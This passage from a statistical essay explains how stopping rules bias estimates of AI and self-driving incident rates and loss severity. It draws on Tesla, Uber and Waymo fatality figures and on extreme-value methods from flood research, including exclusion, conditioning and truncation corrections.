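The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, fails badly with so few incidents. For a count of one, it runs from about −1 to 3, but a rate can't be negative. Belzile and Davison warn that intervals of this type can be "appallingly bad" for small probabilities.

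### The first deaths in automated driving

In a 2016 statement, reprinted in Jalopnik's *The First Fatal Crash In A Self-Driving Car Has Happened*, Tesla reported one known death in 130 million Autopilot miles, compared with averages of one per 94 million miles in the US and about one per 60 million worldwide. Tesla's figure is based on a single incident. Applying the failure-ended formula to it gives a 95% interval from one death per 35 million miles to one per 5 billion, so Autopilot could have been anywhere from more than twice as deadly as the average American vehicle to fifty times safer.

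Tesla also claimed, as quoted by WRAL TechWire, that Autopilot with an attentive driver brought a "statistically significant improvement in safety" over manual driving. The death count can't support that, because if Autopilot had been as deadly as the US average, it would have had a 25% chance of going at least 130 million miles before the first death.

The exposure is slightly uncertain too. Tesla published its figure almost eight weeks after the crash, so some of the miles may have been driven after it. If 30 million were, $T$ is 100 million, and the interval runs from one death per 27 million miles to one per 4 billion, a small change for such a wide interval. Missed deaths could matter more. Tesla's statement, which Fortune (2016) also quoted, covered only "known" deaths, and a single earlier death that nobody had connected with Autopilot would double the standard estimate.

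In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's test cars had driven roughly 3 million miles by then. Commentators compared this with the rate for human drivers, about one death per 92 million miles, which made Uber's cars look thirty times as deadly. But the failure-ended interval for Uber's death rate runs from one per 0.8 million miles to one per 118 million, so it just includes the human rate.

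The evidence against Uber was still much stronger than the evidence in Tesla's favour. A fleet as safe as ordinary traffic would have had only a 3% chance of killing someone so early. But several companies were testing driverless cars in 2018, and a first death at any of them would have led to similar articles. Judging whether driverless test cars in general were dangerous would require counting the whole industry's mileage, which would make the early death less surprising.

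### How many miles are enough

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to settle such comparisons. Their benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They found that:

- 275 million miles without a death would give 95% confidence that the cars were no deadlier than the benchmark. A fleet with exactly the benchmark rate has a 5% chance of getting that far.
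- Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the benchmark rate.
- If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, it would take 5 billion miles to have an even chance of proving it, and 11 billion to have an 80% chance. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that models from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, because Kalra and Paddock used the binomial distribution for that figure. It also matters little at 5 billion miles, where a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have about 43 deaths. It matters for much safer cars, which could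 be shown to beat the benchmark with only a handful of deaths. By the exact time-ended formula, showing this with 95% one-sided confidence takes 435 million miles for a fleet with one death and 578 million for a fleet with two.

These distances depend on the stopping rule. A company that reports on a date it chose in advance, and has had one death by then, needs 435 million miles. If it reports when the first death happens, it needs only 275 million miles before that death. A company that can pick its rule afterwards has an incentive to pick the easier one. Neither distance works for a company that restarts the count after every death, perhaps because it has updated the software. Even if its cars are no safer than the benchmark, each restart gives it a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, so it will eventually succeed.

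By September 2025, Waymo's driverless cars had covered 127 million miles (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025), close to Tesla's exposure in 2016. A year later, the total had reached 271 million (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026). Waymo times its updates to match the crash-reporting schedule of NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, so its record is time-ended. It uses exact Poisson intervals, which suit such a record.

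Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. Over 220.6 million miles through March 2026, Waymo reported 47 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 94% reduction. That implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 50. The 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference, but the comparison depends on how well the human benchmark matches Waymo's routes.

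Waymo's city figures show why a count of zero should be reported with the number of crashes expected. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in these crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, its benchmark implies about 8 crashes over the distance it drove, so a fleet no better than human drivers would have had less than a 0.1% chance of having no crashes. In Atlanta, Waymo puts the expected number at only 1.2, so such a fleet would have had a 30% chance of having none.

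Even 271 million miles is a small sample for estimating a death rate. At RAND's benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so whether a single crash is counted can change the conclusion. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported one such case from Dallas in August. According to police, a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so it would seem to include this one, but someone counting only deaths that better driving software could have prevented would probably leave it out. Anyone who calculated Waymo's death rate because of the Dallas crash would be doing a failure-ended analysis, even though Waymo's own updates are time-ended.

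### The objection from the likelihood principle

Supporters of the likelihood principle would object to correcting for the stopping rule. If Autopilot had the US average death rate, the chance of a record at least as good as Tesla's was 25% if the plan was to drive until someone died, and 60% if the plan was to drive 130 million miles and count the deaths. But the likelihood is proportional to $\lambda e^{-130\lambda}$ under either plan, with $\lambda$ in deaths per million miles. It seems strange for the strength of the evidence to depend on an intention that Tesla may never have had.

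James Berger and Robert Wolpert defended this position in their book *The Likelihood Principle*. *Stopping rules and the likelihood function* (Lindsey, 1997) quotes their case of an experimenter who forgets to record the stopping rule and then dies. Berger and Wolpert find it unappealing to have to guess the rule before analysing the data. The argument has some force for AI incidents, since analysts may have to guess a company's stopping rule from a press statement.

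A Bayesian analysis shows how someone can do without the rule. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes which rates were plausible before the data came in. For a Poisson rate, the convenient choice is a gamma distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, which works roughly as if the analyst had already seen $a$ incidents in $b$ units of exposure. After $r$ incidents in exposure $E$, the updated distribution is also a gamma, with parameters $a + r$ and $b + E$, and its mean is

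$$\frac{a + r}{b + E}$$

The stopping rule doesn't appear in the calculation. Suppose an engineer in 2016 thought Autopilot was probably about as safe as the average vehicle, but was very unsure, and chose $a = 1$ and $b = 94$ million miles. Tesla's record would change the estimate from one death per 94 million miles to two per 224 million miles, or one per 112 million. The 95% interval would run from one death per 40 million miles to one per 925 million, whichever plan Tesla had followed.

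This estimate needs no correction if the prior is right. Among many fleets whose true death rates vary exactly as the prior describes, those whose first death came at 130 million miles would have an average rate of one death per 112 million miles, matching the engineer's estimate. The prior also prevents the wild overestimates that come from very early failures. If the true rate were one death per 94 million miles and the engineer always calculated the estimate at the first death, the estimates would average 1.19 times the true rate, whereas the standard estimate has no finite average.

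With only one incident, though, the answer depends heavily on the prior. Choosing a supposedly uninformative prior doesn't remove this dependence, because there are several and they give different results. Setting $a$ and $b$ to zero gives exactly the failure-ended interval, while setting $a$ to 1 and $b$ to zero gives the upper limit of the time-ended one. Jeffreys's rule, a common method for choosing such priors, gives different priors for the two designs. Berger and Wolpert think an experimenter's prior knowledge belongs in the prior, but Lindsey asks whether a Bayesian can legitimately analyse the data if nobody recorded the prior either.

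Repeated use is still a problem. Suppose an insurer sets the premium for each new AI product when the product first fails, using a prior too weak to affect the estimate. About 63% of its failure-rate estimates will be too high, some enormously so. A Bayesian can reply that the insurer should have based its prior on all its earlier products, including those that have never failed. That is a good answer for an insurer with a long record of similar products, but it helps less with a new kind of harm, where there is little to base a prior on.

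### When the stopping rule can be ignored

The disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem, because the likelihood principle does not protect against selective reporting. Suppose 100 companies each drive 10 million miles in a year, with a true death rate of one per 100 million miles, and a company publishes its record only if someone dies. About ten will publish. Nearly all of them will report one death in 10 million miles, and a reader who sees only those reports will think the cars are ten times deadlier than they are.

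A strict Bayesian would have to correct for this too, because the reader's data have a different likelihood. The reader could never have seen a record without a death, so the probability of $k$ deaths has to be conditional on there being at least one. If $\mu = \lambda E$ is the expected number of deaths, then

$$P(k \mid k \geq 1) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!\,(1 - e^{-\mu})}$$

For a record with one death, this likelihood equals $\mu/(e^\mu - 1)$, which rises as $\mu$ approaches zero. With no other information, the best-fitting rate after a single published death is therefore zero, matching the exclusion estimate. High rates still fit badly, and at $\mu = 5$ the likelihood is only about 3% of its maximum. The formula is a simple example of a conditional likelihood, the type of correction Barlow and colleagues developed for floods.

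It is better to find out how far the silent companies drove, if possible. Dividing ten deaths by a billion miles then gives the right rate with no correction.

Lindsey accepts that an analyst can ignore the stopping rule, but only if the rule meets three conditions. One is that the rule must not depend on the unknown rate in any way that the recorded data don't capture. A company would break this condition if it ended a trial early because its engineers privately knew that failures were becoming more likely.

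The second condition is that the decision to stop must not depend on later results that the analyst leaves out. In Lindsey's example, an experimenter makes four observations but reports only the first three if the fourth is a failure. A company does something similar if it learns of an incident on the 29th and then decides to end the month's count on the 28th. Lindsey compares this condition with the statistician Donald Rubin's work on missing data, in which analysts can ignore why data are missing only if the reason depends solely on data they have observed and reported.

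Finally, the rule must not make some answers impossible. Lindsey discusses experiments that continue until the average is far enough from zero, so the estimate can't be near zero even if the true value is. A company that publishes its crash rate only once the rate looks better than that of human drivers has the same problem, because readers never see an unfavourable figure.

Tesla's record probably meets these conditions if the company would have announced the first death whenever it came. A Bayesian could then use the record as it stands, while someone concerned with bias would use the failure-ended interval. Anthropic's search of its test transcripts is harder to classify because OpenAI's failure prompted it. If failures at the two laboratories are related, OpenAI's incident is evidence about Anthropic's rate, and the analyst would have to include that incident and OpenAI's exposure in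 the model. This extends Lindsey's argument to a case Lindsey didn't consider.

Even when the rule is ignorable, the analyst should keep the date of every incident. Lindsey imagines a coin that lands heads, then tails four times, then heads again, and keeps repeating this pattern. The totals look ordinary, but the order shows that the tosses aren't independent. For AI incidents, the main worry is a changing rate. A company with five severe incidents spread over five years has the same $r$ and $T$ as one whose five incidents all came in the final month, but the second company has a much more urgent problem.

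## Estimating severity when the record ends on its largest event

To estimate how bad the rarest incidents could be, an analyst has to fit a curve to the large values on record and extend it beyond them. If the record ends because a very large incident happened, that last value affects the curve more than any other.

### Distributions for extremes

Flood engineers often keep only the largest flow in each year. R. A. Fisher, Leonard Tippett and Boris Gnedenko showed in the first half of the 20th century that, under mild conditions, maxima of this kind approximately follow one family of distributions, whatever the distribution of the individual flows. This family is the *generalised extreme value distribution*. It gives the probability that a year's maximum is no larger than $x$ as

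$$G(x) = \exp\left\{-\left[1 + \xi\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

The location $\mu$ moves the whole curve up or down the scale, and $\sigma$ stretches it. The shape $\xi$ controls the tail:

- If $\xi$ is positive, the tail thins out slowly. Far enough out, doubling the size of an event divides its frequency by about $2^{1/\xi}$, which is 32 for a shape of 0.2 and only 4 for a shape of 0.5.
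- If $\xi$ is zero, the tail is exponential, and each extra metre of water or million dollars of loss divides the frequency by the same factor. The formula becomes $\exp\{-e^{-(x-\mu)/\sigma}\}$.
- If $\xi$ is negative, there is a largest possible value, $\mu - \sigma/\xi$.

In applications, according to Belzile and Davison, estimates of the shape are rarely below −0.3 and very often close to zero.

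Setting $G(x)$ to $1 - 1/y$ and solving gives the $y$-year return level,

$$x_y = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left\{\left[-\log\left(1 - \frac{1}{y}\right)\right]^{-\xi} - 1\right\}$$

With $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, the return levels for three shapes are:

| Shape | 10-year level | 200-year level | 1,000-year level | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 6.9 | none |
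| 0.2 | 2.8 | 9.4 | 14.9 | none |

The three curves are close together at ten years, where an analyst might have data, but far apart at 1,000 years, where the analyst has none.

Keeping one value a year wastes data if several large events happened in the same year. The alternative is to pick a high threshold $u$ and keep every value above it. The amount by which a value exceeds $u$ then approximately follows the *generalised Pareto distribution*,

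$$H(x) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma_u}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The shape is the same as before, while the scale $\sigma_u$ depends on the threshold. If an average of $\tau$ values a year exceed $u$, the return level is

$$x_y = u + \frac{\sigma_u}{\xi}\left[(y\tau)^{\xi} - 1\right]$$

Suppose an insurer sees two AI-related losses a year above $10 million, and $\sigma_u$ is $20 million. The 200-year loss is about $130 million with a shape of zero, $241 million with a shape of 0.2, and $770 million with a shape of 0.5.

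This method usually gives more precise estimates because it uses more of the extreme data, but they depend on the threshold. A low threshold includes ordinary events that don't follow the formula, and a high one leaves too few values to fit. Barlow and colleagues focus on yearly maxima partly for this reason.

Even a perfectly estimated return level is a poor guide to the largest event in a long period, because the largest flood in 200 years has about a 63% chance of exceeding the 200-year level. Belzile and Davison prefer to estimate the distribution of that maximum directly, for example its median over 50 years.

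### Why the largest value has the most influence

Suppose an analyst is choosing between shapes of 0 and 0.2, again with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$. A yearly maximum of 1 is 1.14 times as likely if the shape is 0, while a maximum of 8 is nearly ten times as likely if the shape is 0.2. It would take about 18 years with a maximum of 1 to cancel out a single year with a maximum of 8. That single year would also rule out a shape of −0.2, for which the largest possible value is 5.

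Adding the 2015 flood to the river Lune's record raised the estimated shape parameter from −0.07 to 0.04, so the fitted distribution no longer had a largest possible flood.

Errors in the estimated shape also don't cancel out when the analyst converts it into a return level. If the true shape is 0.2, and half the analyses estimate 0 and half estimate 0.4, the estimates are right on average. But they produce 200-year levels of 5.3 and 18.3, which average 11.8, above the true level of 9.4. Barlow and colleagues show that this overestimate occurs at every return period of practical interest, because return levels rise faster and faster as the shape increases. A stopping rule that pushes the estimated shape upwards makes the overestimate worse.

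### An exact result for exponential losses

For most extreme-value distributions, nobody can work out the effect of a stopping rule with algebra alone. Barlow and colleagues did so for the exponential distribution, which is the generalised Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of zero. Its only unknown is the average, $1/\beta$. The return level that one observation in $y$ exceeds is $(\log y)/\beta$, so if the estimated average is 10% too high, every estimated return level is also 10% too high.

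Suppose the analysis happens the first time an observation exceeds a fixed threshold, and that one observation in $k$ is large enough to do so. The relative biases are then

$$\text{standard: } \frac{\log k}{k-1}\left(\frac{k\log k}{k-1} - 1\right) \qquad \text{exclusion: } -\frac{\log k}{k-1}$$

For three thresholds, the formulas give:

| Share of observations above the threshold | Bias of the standard estimate | Bias of the exclusion estimate |
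|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | +40% | −26% |
| 1 in 100 | +17% | −5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | +4% | −0.7% |

The standard estimate is at its worst, about 41% too high, when roughly one observation in seven exceeds the threshold. An analysis with so little data would be very unreliable even without this error.

To see where the 17% comes from, suppose that losses from AI failures follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $1 million, and that an insurer orders an analysis after the first loss above $4.6 million, which one failure in 100 exceeds. The earlier losses are all below that threshold, so they average only $0.953 million. The final loss averages $5.6 million, because exponential losses above $4.6 million exceed it by $1 million on average.

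If the final loss always made up exactly 1% of the record, these figures would combine to give $1 million, the right answer. But the records vary in length. The final loss makes up 5% of a record with 20 losses and 0.33% of one with 300, and short records raise its average share more than long ones lower it. Its share averages 4.7%, so the estimate averages

$$0.953 + 0.047 \times (5.605 - 0.953) \approx 1.17$$

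If there was at least one earlier loss, leaving out the final loss gives an average of $0.953 million (the 5% underestimate), however long the record is.

On this evidence, excluding the trigger event looks like the better choice. At a threshold of one in 1,000, its bias is about a sixth of the standard estimate's. However, this result assumes the analyst already knows the tail is exponential. In that case, the small losses are enough to estimate the large ones, so leaving out one large loss does little damage. An analyst who also has to estimate the tail's shape depends much more on the excluded event.

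### When the threshold depends on earlier data

The bias of the standard estimate disappears in the exponential case if the threshold is variable, meaning that the analysis happens when an observation exceeds the return level estimated from earlier observations. Barlow and colleagues prove this for gamma distributions with a known shape parameter (a different quantity from $\xi$), which include the exponential. They assume that some initial data came in before the rule applied.

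The proof relies on every estimated return level being a multiple of the average so far. For exponential losses, the estimated one-in-200 level is 5.3 times the average. After 20 losses, the insurer therefore stops if the next one is more than 5.3 times their average, or equivalently more than 21% of the total for all 21. If every loss had been ten times larger, the insurer would have stopped at the same point.

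Gamma variables have the special property that these shares are independent of the total. A record whose last loss made up an unusually large share is therefore no more likely to have a high total than any other record. The average of a record that stops at the 21st loss has the same distribution as the average of any 21 losses, and the standard estimate is unbiased.

Informally, the rule is more likely to stop the record when the earlier losses happened to be small, because small losses produce a low threshold. The large final loss offsets this, and in the gamma case it does so exactly.

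Leaving out the trigger event is therefore also a bigger mistake under a variable rule. In the example, the last loss makes up at least 21% of the total, so removing it lowers the average by at least 17%. The average with it was unbiased, so the estimate without it is at least 17% too low for records of this length. Under a fixed threshold that one loss in 200 exceeds, it would be less than 3% too low. An analyst who ignores the stopping rule when choosing between the two estimates could easily pick the worse one.

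The exact result doesn't carry over to distributions whose tail shape the analyst has to estimate. For those, Barlow and colleagues used simulations.

### Bias and coverage in simulated records

Barlow and colleagues simulated records of yearly maxima from generalised extreme value distributions with $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 1$ and a shape of 0.2 or −0.2. Each record started with ten historical values that could not end the record. They then added new values until one exceeded the threshold, which had a return period between 20 and 2,000 years. For each combination they simulated thousands of records, up to 100,000 for the bias under a fixed threshold, and compared the estimated 200-year return level with the true one. They did the same for the 50-year and 1,000-year levels, and found that the errors were larger for levels with longer return periods.

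Two features of the design make the estimates look better than they might in practice. Barlow and colleagues used the same ten historical values in every record, spread evenly over the true distribution, because three parameters are almost impossible to estimate from a very short random record. An analyst's first ten years of real data could be much less representative. They also left out the most extreme estimates before averaging because a few records produced absurdly high return levels, which probably hides some of the upward bias.

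They calculated confidence intervals by *profile likelihood*. For each possible return level, this method finds the parameters that fit the data best and keeps the return level if the fit is nearly as good as the best overall. The resulting interval can stretch much further upwards than downwards, which is appropriate when the data set a lower limit on the size of rare events but hardly any upper limit. Intervals based on a standard error perform much worse, even without a stopping rule. In simulations by Belzile and Davison with 20 maxima, 99% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 81% to 85% of the time.

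The results for the 200-year level were:

| Stopping rule | Estimate | Bias | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Standard | Too high | 95–98% for a shape of 0.2, 97.5–99.5% for −0.2 |
| Fixed threshold | Exclusion | Too low | Mostly 80–95% |
| Variable threshold | Standard | Slightly too high | 96–98% |
| Variable threshold | Exclusion | Too low, by more than under a fixed threshold | About 95%, falling to 83–87% for rarer triggers |

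An estimate can be too high on average even though its intervals contain the true value more often than intended. The trigger event raises the estimated shape, which raises the interval's upper limit far more than its lower one, so the wider interval still includes the true value. Under a fixed threshold, the upper limit was too low in only 1–2% of records, compared with the intended 2.5%. An agency that designed its defences to withstand the upper limit would nearly always be safe, but it would often pay for far more protection than it needed.

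The exclusion estimate has narrow intervals, and nearly all their failures came from upper limits below the true return level, which is the more dangerous direction. When the true shape was 0.2 and the threshold had a return period of less than 50 years, the average estimated shape was below 0.1. With the other parameters correct, a shape of 0.1 would lower the 200-year level by 26%. Some of the fitted distributions even had a largest possible value below the event that the analyst had left out.

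The amount of data the analyst leaves out also matters. In a second set of simulations, using the generalised Pareto distribution with about ten exceedances a year, Barlow and colleagues let each record run to the end of its final year. For the exclusion estimate they dropped that whole year, which removed several smaller exceedances along with the trigger event and made the estimated shape more variable than in the standard estimate. An analyst of AI losses who discards the entire quarter in which a failure occurred would also lose useful data.

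Short records can cause underestimates even without a stopping rule. Belzile and Davison fitted the generalised Pareto distribution to samples of 20 to 50 exceedances and found that the estimated shape tended to be too low. The estimated scale was too high, which partly offset this, but estimates far into the tail were still generally too small. *The Effect of a Short Observational Record on the Statistics of Temperature Extremes* (Zeder, 2023) found that short records also generally led to underestimates of high return levels in climate-model data. Before the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, the temperature record implied that such heat was impossible there. Dropping the trigger event from a short record therefore tends to make an existing underestimate worse.

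### Why another simulation found the opposite

In *Timing and spatial selection bias in rapid extreme event attribution*, Miralles and Davison found that the coverage of the standard estimate falls as the trigger event gets more extreme. Barlow and colleagues reported high coverage, but the two studies averaged their simulations over different records, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

If a simulation caps the record length and the threshold is very high, many records reach the cap before any value exceeds the threshold, so they don't end on a trigger event. To avoid this, Miralles and Davison gave every record exactly 200 values: ten historical ones, 189 below the threshold and a final one above it. They simulated 1,000 records for each threshold. With a shape parameter of 0.2, the standard estimate of the 200-year level was too high, and the bias grew with the threshold's return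 period.

When the record length can vary, a threshold with a return period of 2,000 years produces records that last about 2,000 years on average. A 2,000-year event is not unusual in a record that long. Only about one record in ten ends within 200 years, but in those the final event is much larger than one would expect from the rest of the data. Miralles and Davison looked only at records of this kind, whereas Barlow and colleagues averaged them with the longer ones.

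The exponential case shows the connection exactly. Using the same averages as before, but considering only the records that end at the $n$-th observation, the relative bias of the standard estimate is

$$\frac{\log k}{k-1}\left(\frac{k}{n} - 1\right)$$

The estimate is too high if the record is shorter than the return period of the threshold, unbiased if the two are equal, and slightly too low if the record is longer. For a threshold that one observation in 2,000 exceeds, the bias is +38% when the record stops at the 20th observation, +3.4% at the 200th and zero at the 2,000th. Averaging this formula over all possible record lengths gives the result Barlow and colleagues derived.

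Which simulation is more useful depends on who is using it. A flood agency that wants to know how well its policy works over many rivers and decades should average over records of every length. An analyst with one record already knows its length, and has good reason to care about the errors in estimates from records of that length. But an analyst who looks only at those records ignores the evidence in the length itself, since a long wait suggests that the event is rare.

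AI incident records cover only a few years. If a trigger event is a kind of failure that happens only once in several decades, the short-record results apply, and the standard estimate will probably be much too high. But nobody knows the true return period of an AI failure that has happened once. If failures that severe are common, it is not unusual for a short record to contain one, and the bias may be small.

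Miralles and Davison conclude that an analyst who can't correct for the stopping rule should usually leave out the trigger event. The coverage results from Barlow and colleagues are a reason for caution, because intervals estimated without that event tend to understate the worst plausible outcomes. The advice also has an exception when the estimated shape parameter is negative, because leaving out the event may make it look impossible.

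### The return period of the trigger event

After a disaster, people usually want to know how rare it was. This is harder to estimate than a return level. A river's 200-year level is fixed, but the return period of the event that ended the record depends on the size of that event, which was a matter of chance.

Knowing that an event is the largest on record doesn't help much in estimating how rare it is. In a record of 50 independent years, the true return period of the largest event has a 95% chance of being between 14 and about 2,000 years. Calling the biggest failure in five years of data a "five-year event" is therefore little more than a guess.

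Fitting a distribution also uses the sizes of the other events, but Miralles and Davison found that the results are still very poor. They simulated records of 50 to 100 values from a distribution with a shape parameter of 0.2. In each record, the earlier values were below a threshold with a return period of 100, 150 or 200 years, and the last value had a true return period of 200, 400 or 1,000 years. They estimated the last value's return period in 1,000 records for each combination of settings.

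As expected, an ordinary fit tended to underestimate the return period when it included the event and overestimate it when it didn't. Either way, the estimates varied so much that an event with a true return period of 1,000 years might easily get an estimate anywhere from 250 to 4,000 years. Allowing for the stopping rule reduced the bias but left most of the spread, because no correction can add information missing from a record of 50 or 100 values.

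Real estimates can be wrong by much more. Belzile and Davison mention an earlier analysis of the 1999 Vargas rainfall, in which a fit to the yearly maxima up to 1998 gave a return period of about 18 million years. More sophisticated models gave far more reasonable return periods, so the figure was mainly the result of a fitted tail that the earlier data had made much too thin.

Miralles and Davison recommend avoiding return periods for particular events where possible, and never giving one without its uncertainty. The same caution should apply to calling an AI failure a "once-in-a-century" event. It may be safer to choose a threshold in advance, such as a loss of $100 million, and estimate how often losses exceed it. The stopping rule can still bias that estimate, but the threshold doesn't depend on the size of the latest failure.

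### Why rates and tails need different treatment

Dropping the trigger event corrects a simple count, but in a severity estimate it leaves only events too small to prompt an analysis.

The insurer that orders an analysis after the first loss above $4.6 million illustrates both effects. Suppose failures occur as a Poisson process. If the insurer leaves the final loss out of the count but keeps the full exposure, it underestimates the overall failure rate by only 1% on average. If it leaves the same loss out of the severity estimate, it underestimates the average loss by 5%, even if it knows the tail is exponential. If it has to estimate the tail's shape, its estimates for the rarest losses could be much further off.

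An insurer estimating both frequency and severity can therefore leave the trigger out of the count but keep it in the severity data. The severity estimate will then usually be too high unless the insurer also adjusts for the stopping rule. The insurer should state both choices, or a reader who sees 100 losses in one calculation and 101 in the other will suspect a mistake.

Without a severity model, the insurer would have to estimate the rate by counting losses above $4.6 million. Its record contains exactly one, and dropping it would leave an estimated rate of zero. Fitting a distribution avoids this by using the smaller losses to estimate how often large ones happen, but it assumes that small and large losses follow the same curve. This is plausible for floods on one river, but less obviously so for AI failures, where a $300 million loss may have quite different causes from a $1 million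 one.

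## Choosing a correction for the severity estimate

An insurer that orders an analysis after a huge loss will usually overestimate the rarest losses if it keeps that loss in the severity data, and underestimate them if it doesn't. Barlow and colleagues propose two ways to keep the loss while correcting for its role in prompting the analysis. Both give a *conditional estimate*, whose likelihood accounts for the record ending when a loss passed a threshold.

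### Full and partial conditioning

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the probability density of a value $x$, and $F(x;\theta)$ the probability of a value no larger than $x$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the unknown parameters, which for yearly maxima are the location, scale and shape. The standard likelihood of a record with $n$ values multiplies their densities:

$$L_{\text{standard}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i;\theta)$$

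Let $s_i$ be the threshold in force when $x_i$ arrived. Under a fixed rule it is always $c$. Under a variable rule it is the $k$-year return level estimated from the values before $x_i$. The record continued after each of the first $n-1$ values, so they were all below their thresholds, and it ended at $x_n$, which was above. *Full conditioning* uses both facts:

$$L_{\text{full}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{f(x_i;\theta)}{F(s_i;\theta)} \times \frac{f(x_n;\theta)}{1-F(s_n;\theta)}$$

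The formula divides the density of each earlier value by the chance of a value below the threshold. A value above the threshold would have ended the record, so the absence of such values from the earlier years is no longer evidence of a thin tail. The formula divides the density of the last value by the chance of exceeding the threshold. The record had to end with a value above the threshold, so the only new information is how far above it the last value was.

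*Partial conditioning* adjusts only the last value:

$$L_{\text{partial}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n-1} f(x_i;\theta) \times \frac{f(x_n;\theta)}{1-F(s_n;\theta)}$$

If 47 years pass without a flood above the threshold, such floods are probably rare. Partial conditioning keeps this evidence, unlike full conditioning. Under a fixed threshold, full conditioning discards it by dividing the standard likelihood by $F(c)^{n-1}\{1-F(c)\}$, the probability that the record would last exactly $n$ years.

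In practice, analysts maximise the logarithm:

$$\ell_{\text{full}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \log\frac{f(x_i;\theta)}{F(s_i;\theta)} + \log\frac{f(x_n;\theta)}{1-F(s_n;\theta)}$$

*Timing and spatial selection bias in rapid extreme event attribution*, the source of this formula, has a slip in equation 7. The first sum runs to $T$, the number of values in the record, but should end at $T-1$, as equation 4 shows. As printed, the formula includes the trigger event in the likelihood twice, once as though it had been below the threshold. The slip also appears in the doctoral thesis that reprints the paper, Miralles (2023), *Wind, Hail, and Climate Extremes*.

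Values from before the rule applied, such as the first ten years of the Lune record, had no threshold to stay below, so they enter the full likelihood with their ordinary densities. Miralles points out that the formula is only approximate when the thresholds depend on earlier extremes. The exact version requires the probability that a record would stay below a moving threshold for years and then pass it, averaged over every way the earlier values could have turned out. Miralles does not know how much the approximation affects the estimates. But Barlow and colleagues used it in their simulations of the variable rule, so the performance they report already includes any error it causes.

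AI losses arrive one at a time, so an insurer would probably model every loss above some level $u$ instead of yearly maxima. Belzile and Davison derive the same corrections for this case by treating the events as a Poisson process. If $h$ and $H$ are the density and distribution function of the generalised Pareto distribution, and the record ends with the first loss above a higher level $s$, the full conditional likelihood is proportional to

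$$\frac{h(y_{\text{last}}-u)}{1-H(s-u)} \prod_{j} \frac{h(y_j-u)}{H(s-u)}$$

where $y_j$ are the earlier losses. This likelihood contains no information about how often losses happen, because it is conditional on both their number and the length of the record. The insurer has to estimate the rate separately, for example by leaving the trigger event out of the count.

### A small example

Suppose an insurer has recorded nineteen AI losses totalling $19 million, none above $3 million, when a $7 million loss prompts an analysis. If losses follow an exponential distribution, the standard estimate of the average loss is $1.30 million and the exclusion estimate is $1 million.

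Partial conditioning here means subtracting the threshold from the total before dividing by the number of losses. If the insurer would have ordered the analysis after any loss above $4.6 million, the estimate is $(26 - 4.6)/20$, or $1.07 million. The last loss contributes only the $2.4 million by which it exceeded the threshold. Full conditioning has to be solved numerically and gives $1.15 million. This is higher because it also accounts for the earlier losses each being at most $4.6 million.

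The threshold was an assumption, and other values give quite different results:

| Estimated average loss ($ million) | Threshold of $3 million | Threshold of $4.6 million | Threshold of $6.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Full conditioning | 1.86 | 1.15 | 0.97 |
| Partial conditioning | 1.15 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| Exclusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of $3 million, full conditioning gives a higher estimate than making no correction. It does not use the fact that nineteen losses in a row stayed below $3 million, which is the best evidence in the record that large losses are rare. With a threshold of $6.8 million, the last loss exceeds the threshold only slightly, which suggests a thin tail, so both conditional estimates fall below the exclusion estimate.

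Over many records with a fixed threshold that one loss in $k$ exceeds, partial conditioning has a relative bias of

$$-\frac{\log k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\log k}{k-1}\right)$$

This bias is always slightly closer to zero than that of the exclusion estimate. At one in 10 it is −19%, compared with −26%. At one in 100 both are between −4% and −5%. Barlow and colleagues found no formula for full conditioning, but in their simulations of exponential data its bias was very small and shrank much faster than that of any other method as the threshold rose.

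### Truncation and bootstrap corrections

Barlow and colleagues also tried truncation, their term for replacing the last value with the threshold. In the insurer's case, the $7 million loss would be replaced with the $4.6 million threshold, and the estimated average would be $1.18 million. Truncation's bias always lies between those of the standard and exclusion estimates. For exponential data, it is the sum of those two biases, or +14% when one loss in 10 exceeds the threshold and +12% when one in 100 does.

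Truncation is easy to explain and nearly always had a smaller error than the standard estimate for exponential data. It also did well under a variable threshold when the tail had an upper limit. Conditioning usually did better under a fixed threshold or with a heavy tail, so Barlow and colleagues did not pursue truncation further.

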